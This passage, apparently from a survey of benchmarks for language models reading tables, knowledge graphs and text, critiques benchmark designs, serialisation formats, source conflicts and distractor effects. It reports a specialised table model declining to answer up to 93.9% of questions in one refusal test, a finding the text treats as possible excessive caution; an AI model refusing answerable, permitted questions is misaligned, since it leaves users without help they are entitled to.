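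The team made 2,869 questions about reinforcement learning (a way of training AI by trial and error), public policy and bioinformatics. Only 963 are multi-hop, meaning that their paths have two or more relations. The "difficult" ones pass through entities with many connections, but their paths aren't necessarily longer. The same method could produce questions with an exact number of hops, but the published results don't separate two-hop questions from four-hop ones.

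Because a model extracts the graph, HybridRAG-Bench is open to errors that SPARTA mostly avoids. In a separate test on 106 documents, the extraction software, EvoKG, recovered 71% of the facts that people had marked. The test didn't measure how many false facts EvoKG extracted. Three annotators checked 300 of the finished questions and judged 96% answerable and 92% of the reference answers correct. Most of the errors were ambiguous questions or questions with several right answers. Gaps in the graph may contribute to this, since a question can appear to have only one answer if the graph is missing the others.

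### How much retrieval adds

Lin and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. Without documents, the models got between 20% and 44% of the questions right. With a simple text search, they got between 36% and 52% right. The effect of the search ranged from a gain of 29.4 percentage points to a loss of 1.8.

The loss came from DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, on the public policy questions. EvoReasoner, in the last column below, is a system that searches the graph and the text together. The figures are percentages of correct answers, as judged by a language model:

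| Question type | Questions | No documents | Text search | EvoReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 238 | 33.7 | 47.7 | 81.4 |
| Single-hop with a condition | 128 | 38.8 | 69.5 | 79.4 |
| Multi-hop | 149 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 62.2 |
| Multi-hop, difficult | 166 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 63.1 |
| Counterfactual | 173 | 85.8 | 11.9 | 47.6 |
| Open-ended | 112 | 50.2 | 70.1 | 86.3 |
| All | 966 | 43.6 | 41.8 | 69.2 |

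The loss comes from the counterfactual questions, which change a detail, such as the method in a study, and ask how the result would differ. A sensible, cautious guess can count as correct, so a model can do well without having read the paper. A model given documents may instead conclude that they don't contain the answer. Lin and colleagues saw this when they supplied only neighbouring facts from the graph, and models often replied that they didn't know.

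Without the counterfactual questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 would score about 34% with no documents and 48% with the text search. Retrieval would then raise its score by 14 points instead of lowering it by almost two. On the difficult multi-hop questions, the text search still made practically no difference.

The largest gain also depends on the baseline. In bioinformatics, Qwen2.5 72B rose from 22.8% to 52.2% with the text search. But it reached 36.3% without any documents when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and compared with that score, the gain is only about 16 points.

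EvoReasoner's high scores also call for caution. The questions follow paths in the graph it searches, and EvoKG, software from the same research, extracted that graph. This gives EvoReasoner an advantage over a text search, which has to piece each path together from separate passages. However, GraphRAG, which builds its own graph from the text, beat EvoReasoner in all three domains when both used Qwen3-VL. Systems can therefore benefit from following links between facts even without the graph behind the questions.

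A model can still answer some questions from memory when they are generated from recent papers. A new paper on reinforcement learning, for example, repeats many old facts that the model may already know. Newer models are also trained on the same papers, so the tester has to generate the questions again from later papers.

### Generated and human-written questions

Generated questions can cover material that people find hard to write questions about. Chen and colleagues limited HybridQA's tables to between 5 and 20 rows so that crowd workers could read them. Only about 1% of HybridQA's answers require a calculation. SPARTA's basketball tables average 3,280 rows, and half of its queries include an operation such as a count, a maximum or an average.

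It is less clear whether people would ask such questions. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o and three graduate students rate the queries for naturalness from 1 to 5. For nested queries, the students' overall ratings were 12.5% higher for SPARTA's method than for the one-shot method, and 117.8% higher than for queries made by filling in templates. The templates were a low baseline, since the second figure means they averaged at most 2.3 out of 5. The raters judged the SQL rather than the finished questions, and the comparison included no questions written by people.

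Some of the published questions are odd. One asks for patients whose payments "exceed the average failed payments greater than 2500". Awkward wording may not affect the score much. When people rephrased 100 of the questions, the F1 of a GPT-5 system that answers by writing programs went from 45.2 to 45.0. But rephrasing keeps the meaning, so it can't show how the system would handle questions that people want answered.

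Running a query guarantees an answer that matches the database, which is a real advantage over a crowd worker's reading of a table. The 100 SPARTA questions in which Park and colleagues found no errors are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. Their own published examples contain two kinds of mistake that running the query doesn't catch:

- **The question and the query differ.** One question asks which Western Conference teams faced the Celtics more than once in the NBA Finals. The query counts only the Finals that the Celtics won, so it would miss a team that beat them twice.
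- **The database is wrong.** Another asks for centres drafted in the first round who later won the award for best defensive player. The answer includes Ben Wallace, whom no team drafted. A model that knows this would lose marks for leaving him out.

The text also differs between SPARTA's domains. In one basketball report, the Nuggets "held Sacramento to just 37 percent from the field", and one system wrongly gave 37% as the Nuggets' own shooting percentage. A template would probably have stated Sacramento's percentage directly. The film and medical questions therefore test whether a model can combine sources, but they are a poor test of whether it can read ordinary prose, so testers should report scores on them separately from the basketball scores.

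## Writing tables, graphs and text into one prompt

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, so a tester supplying a table, some triples and a few passages has to write them all as text, one after another. Researchers call this serialisation. It can lose information from the original layout, and the same facts can take several times as many tokens in one format as in another.

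### Three facts in three forms

Take three facts about Bryan Robson: he played for West Bromwich Albion, he was there from 1974 to 1981, and he scored 46 goals for the club. One sentence of prose can hold all three:

```
Bryan Robson played for West Bromwich Albion from 1974
to 1981 and scored 46 goals for the club.
```

A table needs a header and a row:

```
Player | Club | Years | Goals
Bryan Robson | West Bromwich Albion | 1974–81 | 46
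```

A graph needs three triples:

```
(Bryan Robson, played for, West Bromwich Albion)
(Bryan Robson, years at club, 1974–81)
(Bryan Robson, goals, 46)
```

Relation names appear only once in the table, in the header, which saves space when there are many rows. But without the header, a reader of Robson's row in SKA-Bench couldn't tell that 249 is his number of matches and 46 his number of goals. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the header separate when they divide a table into rows.

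Each triple includes its relation name, so a reader can understand it on its own. But triples split up facts that belong together. If the graph also covers Robson's time at Manchester United, it gains the triples (Bryan Robson, played for, Manchester United) and (Bryan Robson, goals, 100), and the triples don't show which total belongs to which club. Wikidata avoids this with qualifiers, which attach details such as dates to a statement. Software that writes out only the plain triples loses these details.

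Serialisation can also remove the links between table cells and the passages about them, such as those in HybridQA. Without the links, the model has to match the name in the cell with the name in the passage. This is easy for "Bryan Robson" but harder if the table gives only surnames, because Bobby Robson also played for West Bromwich Albion. A tester can preserve the link by writing the passage's title or number next to the cell.

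Tables can be written as text in several formats. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions about invented companies and people, using tables in HTML, Markdown and CSV. HTML, the language of web pages, can record that one cell covers several rows. Markdown, which separates cells with vertical bars, and CSV, which uses commas, have no standard way to show this. In one of the benchmark's tables, a single cell for Seikai University covers two research projects, one on plastics and one on ecosystems. A CSV version has to repeat the university's name, or the second project will appear without a university.

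Most of the models could read simple tables but had trouble with merged cells, even though the HTML contained the necessary information. Nearly all failed when a long table was split into pieces and shuffled. Itai and colleagues had expected this and repeated the header in every piece, but the models often still replied that they couldn't answer. The benchmark has only 54 answerable questions in each language, and the published scores don't separate the formats, so they can't show which format is best.

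### Seven ways to write the same graph

Canedo compared seven formats on the same 125 Wikidata questions. Each question came with an extract of about 50 triples. Canedo wrote the extract in every format and tested six models on each version, making 5,250 runs. Three of the formats were simple prose, a table with one triple per row, and Cypher, a query language for graph databases. The other four, Turtle, N-Triples, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, are standard formats for publishing graph data.

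Here is how three of them express the fact that Sungkyunkwan University is in South Korea:

```
Prose:    Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea.
Cypher:   (n0)-[:COUNTRY]->(n1)
JSON-LD:  "wdt:P17": {"@id": "wd:Q884", "rdfs:label": "South Korea"}
```

In the Cypher version, earlier lines define n0 as the university and n1 as South Korea. In the JSON-LD version, P17 is Wikidata's code for "country", and a model that hasn't learned the code has to guess the relation.

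The average extract took 644 tokens in prose and 2,383 in N-Triples, which spells out a full identifier for every item. This difference in length had no visible effect on accuracy. Prose, the table, Cypher, Turtle and N-Triples all scored an F1 between 0.580 and 0.589. JSON-LD scored 0.503 and RDF/XML 0.495, although both are shorter than N-Triples.

The gap between the best and worst formats was 0.234 on one-hop questions. Canedo attributes this to JSON-LD and RDF/XML giving only codes for relations, while the other five formats gave their names. Among those five, the gap was only 0.021. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the codes from that of the format, because it didn't include JSON-LD with relation names or prose with codes.

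Turtle may also be a counterexample. Canedo counts it among the formats with relation names, but the published sample shows the code P17 followed by a comment that names only South Korea. If the models received Turtle in this form, the format with the highest F1 lacked relation names. But Turtle also had the lowest citation score, which is the share of triples quoted by the models that matched the ones supplied. It scored 0.796, compared with 0.798 for RDF/XML and 0.902 for prose. A low score would be expected if the models had to infer the relation names.

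On three-hop questions, the gap between formats shrank to 0.036. Canedo concludes that format affects how well models read individual facts but makes no measurable difference once they have to combine several. I think the evidence for the second claim is weak. As in Canedo's comparison by number of hops, the longer questions came from a different benchmark, and fewer than half of the three-hop extracts contained all the answers. No format can help a model find answers missing from the extract, so the formats had less room to differ.

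The format mattered less for stronger models. Across all questions, the gap between formats was 0.160 for the three mid-tier models and 0.062 for the three frontier models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order of the triples made no measurable difference.

Scoring can also make a format look worse than it is. Cypher's citation score was at first 0.686 because models quoted its abbreviations, such as n0, and the scoring program recognised only full names. After Canedo fixed the program, the score rose to 0.839.

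Older experiments found larger effects. Canedo's review of earlier work describes one from 2024 in which Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi tested nine ways of describing a graph on PaLM, a now-obsolete family of Google models. Some descriptions presented the links as friendships between people. The choice of description changed accuracy on artificial questions about a graph's structure by between 4.8% and 61.8%. In the same year, Sui and colleagues compared CSV, JSON, HTML and Markdown tables and also found that accuracy depended on the format. These results are a reason to check the format, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a current model.

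Based on these results, the safest choice for a tester is a short format with readable relation names. Prose was almost as accurate as N-Triples and used about a quarter as many tokens.

### Turning every source into text

If tables and graphs can be written as text, a single system can search and read everything. Oguz and colleagues did this in 2022 with UniK-QA, which put passages, table records and graph facts into the same text format. The approach is appealing because it is simple: adding a new kind of source only requires a way to write it as text.

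In *OmniRetrieval*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that converting structured sources to text discards what makes them useful. A database has a schema, which lists its tables and columns, and operators, such as counting rows or joining two tables. Its facts can be preserved as text, but the operators can't be run on that text. A database can answer SPARTA's question about highly rated films with one short query, while a model reading the rows as text has to find and count all 4,877.

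Baek and colleagues compared a shared text index with their own system, which queries each source in that source's query language. With GPT-5.4, the shared index scored 23.0 out of 100 on retrieval, their system scored 46.6, and a search of documents alone scored 13.4.

The paper rightly marks the shared index's result as not comparable. Wikidata has more than 15 billion triples, too many to index, so the index included only those the questions needed and an equal number of random ones, which made the search much easier. But the index used a small model to match questions with text and returned only three items per question. However well a model reads, it can't count over thousands of rows when it is given only three. The result is therefore evidence against searching everything as text, but not against giving a model text to read.

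Their own system also converts its results to text at the end, so that a model can pick out the relevant ones. In practice, the disagreement is about when to convert the data to text. Writing out the biography and the table row loses almost no information for the Middlesbrough question, but for a question about thousands of rows, it is better to run the query first and write out only the result.

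### Why scores don't rank the source types

SKA-Bench scores don't show whether models read graphs better than tables, because the benchmark's graph and table questions are different and come from different datasets. With about 4,000 tokens of evidence, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 81.6 on the graph questions and 61.9 on the table questions. The graph questions average 1.96 answers each, compared with 1.10 for the table questions, so a partly correct answer earns credit more often on the graph questions. Many of the graph questions are also about well-known facts, such as the location of Guatemala, which a model may remember.

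The distractors also differ. Those in the graphs are real neighbouring facts, while language models wrote many of those in the tables. Liu and colleagues say they did not set out to measure differences between source types. To do that, a tester would have to write the same facts in each form and ask the same questions about them.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more reliable, and one such comparison gave a surprising result. TableGPT-2, the model tuned for tables, is based on Qwen2.5 7B. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the general-purpose version of the same base model. These are their F1 scores with about 4,000 and 24,000 tokens of evidence:

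| Evidence | TableGPT-2, 4,000 | Qwen2.5, 4,000 | TableGPT-2, 24,000 | Qwen2.5, 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 24.1 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 28.7 |
| Table and text | 35.9 | 38.5 | 25.6 | 28.6 |
| Graph | 66.8 | 60.0 | 48.5 | 41.0 |
| Graph and text | 64.8 | 76.5 | 46.9 | 51.8 |

The table specialist did worse than the general model on tables, with or without text, at every length tested. It did better only on graphs without text. Liu and colleagues suggest that specialised training made the model less able to handle unfamiliar table formats and other kinds of data. This would explain the table scores, but not why the specialist did better on graphs without text.

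Excessive caution may also explain the gap on questions that mix tables and text. When the required units were missing, TableGPT-2 refused to answer 93.9% of these questions, compared with 80.8% for Qwen2.5. It may also have refused more often when the answer was there. On plain tables the refusal rates were almost equal, at 70.9% and 70.2%, so caution probably doesn't explain the gap there. Both models are now old, but the result is still a good reason to test a specialised model on one's own tables before relying on it.

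### When the sources disagree

So far, all the evidence in a prompt has been consistent. Real sources often disagree, and Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, describe several ways in which Wikipedia tables and Wikidata do so:

- **Different values.** A table gives the elevation of Dakar as 22 metres and Wikidata gives 10 metres, perhaps because the measurements come from different places in the city.
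- **Different dates.** A table puts the season finale of the television series *Designated Survivor* in May 2018, and Wikidata puts it in June 2019. Both are right, but for different seasons.
- **Different detail.** A table gives 1981 as the release year of *Chariots of Fire*, while Wikidata lists six release dates in different countries.
- **Gaps.** A table lists seven actors in *Pirates of the Caribbean*, and the Wikidata query returns only Johnny Depp.

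Careless serialisation can make sources seem to conflict when they don't. If it drops the club names, for example, a triple listing 46 goals for Robson seems to contradict a passage listing 100.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, created conflicts on purpose. They took questions from WebQSP and CWQ, the two Freebase benchmarks, and collected triples and passages that supported the right answer. They then replaced the answer in one source with a plausible wrong one. The prompt warned the models that the evidence might conflict. In 802 of the questions, either source was enough to answer if it was correct. These are the F1 scores of three of the 12 models on those questions:

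| Model | No conflict | Wrong triples | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.0 | 21.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.2 | 46.7 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 84.2 | 54.6 | 62.7 |

All 12 models lost more from wrong triples than from wrong text. This suggests that they tended to believe a triple over a passage.

On another 430 questions that needed both sources, wrong text lowered F1 more than wrong triples did for seven of the 12 models, including GPT-4o and all three reasoning models, relative to the score without a conflict. Zhao and colleagues write that wrong triples did more damage here too, but their own figures don't support this. The comparison was also uneven, because the false text increased the passages from about 50 tokens to 513, while the false graph evidence added only two or three short triples.

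A model can score low in these tests without reasoning badly. If one source gives New York City and the other Los Angeles, and nothing else in the prompt favours either, the model can only choose from memory or guess. In one such case GPT-4o gave both cities, which seems sensible but gets an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of zero.

### Conflicting results about format

*Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by a different team from SKA-Bench's, found a preference for text instead. The researchers took 12,000 pairs of contradictory claims, each with a supporting text, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite some of the texts as tables, triples or infoboxes (the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages). They then asked GPT-4o-mini and nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters about the disputed facts. To limit the effect of memory, they removed any question for which a model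 could already produce the true claim.

In a version where text and structured data contained matching facts, the models mostly chose the text. When they chose one side, they chose a table over text 39.8% of the time, triples 33.6% of the time and an infobox 23.5%. In the main experiment, though, triples did better than tables, so the ranking of the formats varied even within this work.

Models also chose a structured source more often when it had 12 entries than when it had four. They chose it less often when the team damaged its brackets and separators but left the facts intact.

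The two teams' findings may differ because of how directly each source stated the claim. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a triple contained the disputed fact and little else, while the passage could be a long description of a city with one relevant clause. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' test, the structured version was a rewrite of a whole supporting text, so the claim appeared among other facts in both versions. If this is right, models favour whichever source makes the claim more prominent, and the format matters less than it seems. Varying the length of the passage while keeping the triple the same could test this.

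The preference also depends on the model. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) gave seven small open models a series of 16 risk readings and a written summary that pointed to the opposite conclusion. The models had to predict whether the next reading would be high or low. They could easily use either source alone. When the two conflicted, the four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama 3 and Mistral leaned towards the text, and Gemma 2 was the most balanced. Llama and Mistral were also slightly worse at reading the numbers, which may explain part of their preference.

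In other versions of the test, the prompt gave the models a reason to prefer one source. In some, timestamps showed that one source was more recent. In others, one source was unreliable, because either half the readings were missing or a note described the observations behind the summary as incomplete or corrupted. The models followed the dates more consistently than the signs of unreliability. Testers therefore have reason to keep dates when serialising a source, and to check whether a model responds to warnings about quality.

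### Getting models to report a disagreement

Most models in these experiments chose one claim without mentioning the conflict. In the test by Liu, Xu and colleagues, 3% to 24% of answers acknowledged both claims when the sources had different formats. The share was higher when both sources had the same format, reaching 28% to 53% for structured data. Converting everything to one format may therefore help a model detect a contradiction. The team also adjusted three models internally so that they gave equal attention to both sources. This raised the share of answers that mentioned both claims, but did not significantly change which claim the models chose when they gave only one.

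Zhao and colleagues tried changing the prompt instead. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised exact match for 11 of the 12 models when the triples were wrong. When the text was wrong, it made some of the weaker models worse, and models often justified their choice by citing the detail in the passage. The team then had models list every possible answer with an explanation before choosing one. On questions that either source could answer, this raised F1 for all six models they reported when the triples were wrong, but lowered it for five of the six when the text was wrong. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 54.4 to 63.3 with wrong triples and fell from 70.4 to 63.7 with wrong text. The method seems to have shifted the models' reliance from triples towards text more than it improved their judgement.

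When sources contradict each other, Itai and colleagues accept an answer that points out the contradiction or declines to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 gave such an answer every time, while many other models relied on a single source, but each language had only three of these questions. A larger test could add a date or a correction notice to half of its conflicts to show which source is better. A good answer would choose that source in those cases and report the disagreement in the rest.

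## Controlling context length, distractors and order

Questions that need more facts often come with longer contexts and more distractors, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has trouble joining facts. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), a benchmark with questions of two to four hops, each hop adds a separate chain of misleading passages, so a four-hop question has twice as many chains as a two-hop question. Every model did worst on the four-hop questions, but the design doesn't separate the effect of the extra hops from that of the extra distractors.

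### Target lengths and real lengths

Liu and colleagues tried to keep these factors constant in SKA-Bench. When they compared questions that required different numbers of units, they added distractors to each context until it reached a target length of 4,000 tokens for graphs and tables, or 12,000 for sources mixed with text. They shuffled the triples and passages with a fixed random seed but left table rows in their original order. In separate tests, they varied the length and the order.

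The real contexts were often shorter than the targets. These are the average numbers of tokens:

| Evidence | "4k" set | "12k" set | "24k" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 2,831 | 11,394 | 22,037 |
| Table | 3,268 | 12,054 | 23,596 |
| Graph and text | 3,173 | 7,418 | 21,644 |
| Table and text | 3,511 | 11,900 | 23,071 |

At "12k", the table-and-text contexts are 60% longer than the graph-and-text ones, so any difference in score between them may be partly due to length.

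The share of the context needed to answer a question also varies. The long passages needed for a graph-and-text question take up about two-thirds of the average "4k" context but about a tenth of the "24k" context. The "4k" context has room for only one distractor passage.

### How the team made distractors

The original tables averaged fewer than 18 rows, too few to fill these contexts, so GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 took turns writing new ones. The new rows had to leave the answer unchanged, which the team checked in three steps:

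1. DeepSeek-v3 read the question, the answer and the required rows, and wrote a condition that separates required rows from distractors.
2. It compared the new rows with this condition. If a row could help answer the question, a model wrote a replacement.
3. Three experts reviewed the results, found 92.5% of them correct and deleted the faulty rows.

One question asks on which date Colorado State's football team scored no points. The answer is 20 September 1997, when it lost 24–0 to Air Force. DeepSeek-v3's condition was that a distractor must not show Colorado State losing with a score of 0. The prompt for the second step labels the same sentence as the condition for a required row, which reverses its meaning. A capable model may have interpreted the condition correctly anyway, but the error makes the experts' review more important.

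Safe distractors can also be too easy to rule out. The original table lists only games between Colorado State and Air Force. None of the 20 invented rows in the published example is a game between those two teams, and only four involve Colorado State, so a model can skip the other 16 by looking for "Colorado State".

Passage length can also reveal which passages are required. In the "24k" table-and-text set, passages average at most 63 tokens, while the required ones average 204. A model that selected long passages would find the evidence more often than by chance, without using the question.

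*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes how to make harder distractors for training data. A model writes passages that share entities, relations or answer types with the real chain of facts but lead to a wrong conclusion. The team discards any passage that contains the right answer or makes the question ambiguous. For the Middlesbrough question, a good distractor would be a biography of Steve McClaren, who also started as a manager at Middlesbrough, but in 2001.

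### Refusing when only distractors remain

Liu and colleagues didn't need to invent distractors for graphs, because they used every triple that the experts hadn't marked as required. They don't describe checking whether these triples could also answer the question. One distractor for the Guatemala question places the town of Panzós in Alta Verapaz. If another places Panzós in Guatemala, the model can still find the answer after the tester removes all the required units.

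In the refusal test, models saw only distractors. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 91.4% of the graph questions, but only 68.2% of those that mixed graphs with text. Some of the answers counted as mistakes may have been correct because the distractors contained enough evidence.

The prompt also told the model to judge whether the question could be answered and reply "yes" or "no", which is not quite the same as testing whether it refuses to answer. A model might reply "yes" without inventing an answer, or reply "no" but still have guessed if the prompt had asked for an answer. A tester can make the measure more useful by asking the same question with the required units in place, which would expose a model that replies "no" too readily.

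### Scores in longer contexts

Longer contexts lowered the scores for every type of evidence. These are F1 scores in the shortest and longest contexts for three of the eight models, all from 2024 or early 2025:

| Evidence | Target length | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 1k to 24k | 90.0 to 64.7 | 85.3 to 58.6 | 67.5 to 42.3 |
| Table | 1k to 24k | 62.0 to 58.2 | 51.4 to 38.2 | 27.6 to 13.1 |
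| Graph and text | 4k to 24k | 83.1 to 71.9 | 77.4 to 67.4 | 67.0 to 49.3 |
| Table and text | 4k to 24k | 62.2 to 57.0 | 56.5 to 52.0 | 30.3 to 12.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost 25 points on graphs and only four on tables. But a model could easily dismiss many of the invented rows, and the table rows stayed in their original order, so this doesn't show that tables are easier to search. All eight models scored lower when the rows were shuffled at "4k", although DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.3 points.

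In this test, longer contexts also contain more distractors and wider gaps between the required units, so any of the three could have lowered the scores.

### Required units first, scattered or last

To test the effect of order, Liu and colleagues kept the length fixed and put the required units at the beginning, at random positions or at the end. DeepSeek-R1's F1 scores were:

| Evidence | First | Scattered | Last |
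|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, 4k | 89.9 | 81.6 | 89.4 |
| Table, 4k | 67.1 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| Graph and text, 12k | 79.6 | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| Table and text, 12k | 59.3 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

The extra distractors in longer graph contexts did little harm to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 as long as the required triples stayed together. When those triples were scattered, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 90.0 at "1k" to 81.6 at "4k". When they were together at either end of the "4k" context, DeepSeek-R1 scored about as well as it had at "1k", and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 regained most or all of what they had lost.

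Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, give a way to measure how scattered the evidence is. Let L be the length of the context in tokens, S the number of tokens of evidence, and H the distance from the first token of evidence to the last. Then:

Scope = S / L

Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Scope is the share of the context that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the other text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Suppose a 4,000-token context contains two required passages of 100 tokens each. Scope is then 200/4,000, or 5%. Dispersion depends on H, the number of tokens from the start of the first passage to the end of the second. If the passages are next to each other, H is 200 and dispersion is 0. If they are at opposite ends of the context, H is 4,000 and dispersion is 1. If H is 2,100, dispersion is (2,100 − 200)/(4,000 − 200), or 0.5.

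By this measure, random shuffling scatters the evidence more, on average, for questions with more required units, even when length and seed are fixed. If n required units are shuffled among many distractors of similar length, they divide the distractors into n + 1 groups of equal average size. All but the two outer groups lie between required units, so the average dispersion is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.33 for two required units, 0.5 for three and 0.6 for four. A tester can avoid this difference by putting the first and last required units at the same two positions in every context and any others between them.

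Qin and colleagues found that how widely evidence is dispersed in the context still affects recent models' scores. They analysed 6,550 questions from 17 benchmarks, with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models. Scores fell sharply in longer contexts when the evidence was widely dispersed, but stayed fairly stable when it was in one area.

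The average effects were small. With the other factors held constant, the expected score was 1.1 percentage points lower at the 75th percentile of dispersion within a benchmark than at the 25th. The corresponding drops were 1.7 points for length and 2.1 for scope. These figures compare different questions, so other differences between the questions might explain part of the effects. Moving the evidence around while keeping the questions the same would be a stronger test.

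### Why newer models showed no effect

In the Wikidata experiments, which used newer models than the SKA-Bench tests, Canedo found almost no effect of distractors, size or order.

In the distractor test, every prompt had 50 triples, including all those on the path to the answer. The rest were initially facts about nearby entities, and Canedo replaced a growing share of them with triples from an unrelated question. Replacing all of them raised F1 by 0.003, or 0.3 points on the 100-point scale used for SKA-Bench. The only visible harm was a drop in the citation score from 0.914 to 0.888.

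Canedo's size test first produced a surprising result, which turned out to be an error in the comparison. Models seemed to do better with 25 triples than with just the required ones:

| Context | Questions | F1, all questions run | F1, 77 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required triples only | 125 | 0.591 | 0.752 |
| 25 triples | 77 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| 50 triples | 105 | 0.649 | 0.730 |

The software had skipped some questions at some sizes, and those it kept at 25 triples were easier, averaging 1.5 hops. On the 77 questions that ran at every size, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, on all 125 questions, increasing the number of triples from 50 to 200 raised F1 by only 0.007. Putting the required triples first instead of shuffling them lowered F1 by 0.003 when the triples were given in prose, and order made no difference at 200 triples either.

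Several differences between the two sets of experiments could explain the conflict.

*Similarity of distractors.* The results on this point may not conflict. Liu and colleagues also compared near and distant distractors in graph contexts of fixed length. Replacing facts less than two hops away with facts at least four hops away raised GPT-4o's F1 from 72.1 to 74.8, a gain of 2.7 points. Small models were more sensitive, with Qwen2.5 7B gaining 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for Canedo's result runs from −1.9 to +3.1 points, so an effect as large as GPT-4o's is possible.

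Canedo's 200 triples would take about 2,600 tokens in prose, close to the 2,831 tokens of SKA-Bench's "4k" graph contexts. GPT-4o scored 12 points lower on the "4k" contexts than on the "1k" ones, so the length of Canedo's contexts doesn't explain why Canedo found no effect.

The most plausible explanation is the share of the context that was required evidence. Canedo's questions needed an average of 23 triples, partly because many had several answers. Required triples therefore made up 46% of a 50-triple context and about 12% of a 200-triple one. In SKA-Bench's graph contexts, the share was 12% at "1k" and 3% at "4k", so Canedo's lowest share was about the same as SKA-Bench's highest. A high share would also explain why order had no effect, because shuffling can't separate the required triples by much when they make up nearly half the context.

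Many of Canedo's graph extracts lacked some of the answers, so distractors could not have hidden those answers from the model. But replacing the distractors still changed F1 by only +0.004 on the 92 questions whose extracts contained all the answers. Canedo does not report this check for size or order.

Newer models may be better at ignoring distractors, but the SKA-Bench results give only mixed support for this. On graphs, the strong DeepSeek-R1 lost as many points between "1k" and "24k" as the weak Llama 3.1 8B. Qin and colleagues also found that recent models still have trouble with scattered evidence, at least in much longer contexts.

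A tester could separate these explanations by running a current model on SKA-Bench's graph questions with about 34, 150 and 1,200 triples, once with neighbouring facts as distractors and once with unrelated ones.

### The order of passages in a chain

A chain question might be easier for a model if the facts appear in the order the reasoning uses them. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,417 MuSiQue questions with up to 20 passages each, placing the required passages in reasoning order, in reverse, or in the original dataset's order.

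For eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models without further training, neither order changed accuracy by more than about two points compared with the original. After training on MuSiQue, the order of the reasoning raised all eight models' accuracy by 1.0 to 3.7 points. Anyone comparing a specially trained model with a general one should therefore check that the order doesn't favour the trained one.

Huang and colleagues also put up to five distractors between each pair of required passages. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy generally fell as the gaps grew, which they attribute to the distance between the passages. However, the last required passage always stayed at the end of the context, so wider gaps also moved the other required passages earlier. In a two-hop question with 20 passages, for example, adding five distractors moves the first required passage from position 19 to position 14. This change in position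 could explain the fall in accuracy instead.

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* tests the effect of where the required passages appear separately from the effect of the distance between them. The experiment used 18 passages, two of them required, and divided the 18 into beginning, middle and end blocks of six. When both required passages were in the same block, changing the distance between them usually changed accuracy by no more than three points. Moving both to a different block changed it by 8.3 points on average on MuSiQue.

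When the two passages were in different blocks, accuracy was usually close to what it was with both in the worse block. Ministral 8B scored 29.7% with both passages at the beginning, 18.7% with both in the middle and 21.5% with one in each. Position mattered much less in questions about invented news events.

The main tests used small models, with up to 14 billion parameters. When Qwen3 8B reasoned at length before answering, it did about as well with distractors as with only the required passages. For both reasons, current reasoning models may not have the same weakness.

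Distractors between the two facts may also do more harm when they are on topic. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports this for two-hop questions whose passages are in different languages.

### Large effects on single questions

Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, report a much larger effect of order. They removed all the distractors and tried every order of the required passages: two orders for a two-hop question, six for three hops and 24 for four. For four small models, the gap between the best and worst orders was 10 to 26 points of F1, and it grew with the number of hops.

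This is consistent with the small average effects that Huang and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues chose the best and worst orders separately for each question, based on the probability the model gave the correct answer. The best order for one question may be the worst for another, so the effects can cancel out in an average. Someone using the model couldn't choose an order this way without already knowing the answer.

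The growth of the gap with the number of hops is also weaker evidence than it looks. The gap between the best and worst results will usually be larger across 24 orders than across two, even if order has only a random effect. A fairer comparison would try two orders for every question, since some questions have only two.

Testing a question with only one shuffle can give a misleading score. Averaging the scores from several shuffles reduces this problem.

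Another option is to repeat the whole context. If a question has k required passages, k copies of the context contain them in every possible order, because a reader can take the first passage it needs from the first copy, the second from the second, and so on. Yu and colleagues found that two copies gave most of the gain. With distractors included, GPT-4o-mini's F1 on two-hop MuSiQue questions rose from 45.3 to 52.5 with two copies and 52.7 with three. Using two copies also doubles the context length, so a tester should treat repetition as a separate condition.

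The labels between passages can change the effect of position. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in ten models. The models gave the most attention to the first and last documents in a list. This pattern disappeared when the team removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". Testers should therefore keep the same labels in every condition.

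### Separating length from the amount of evidence

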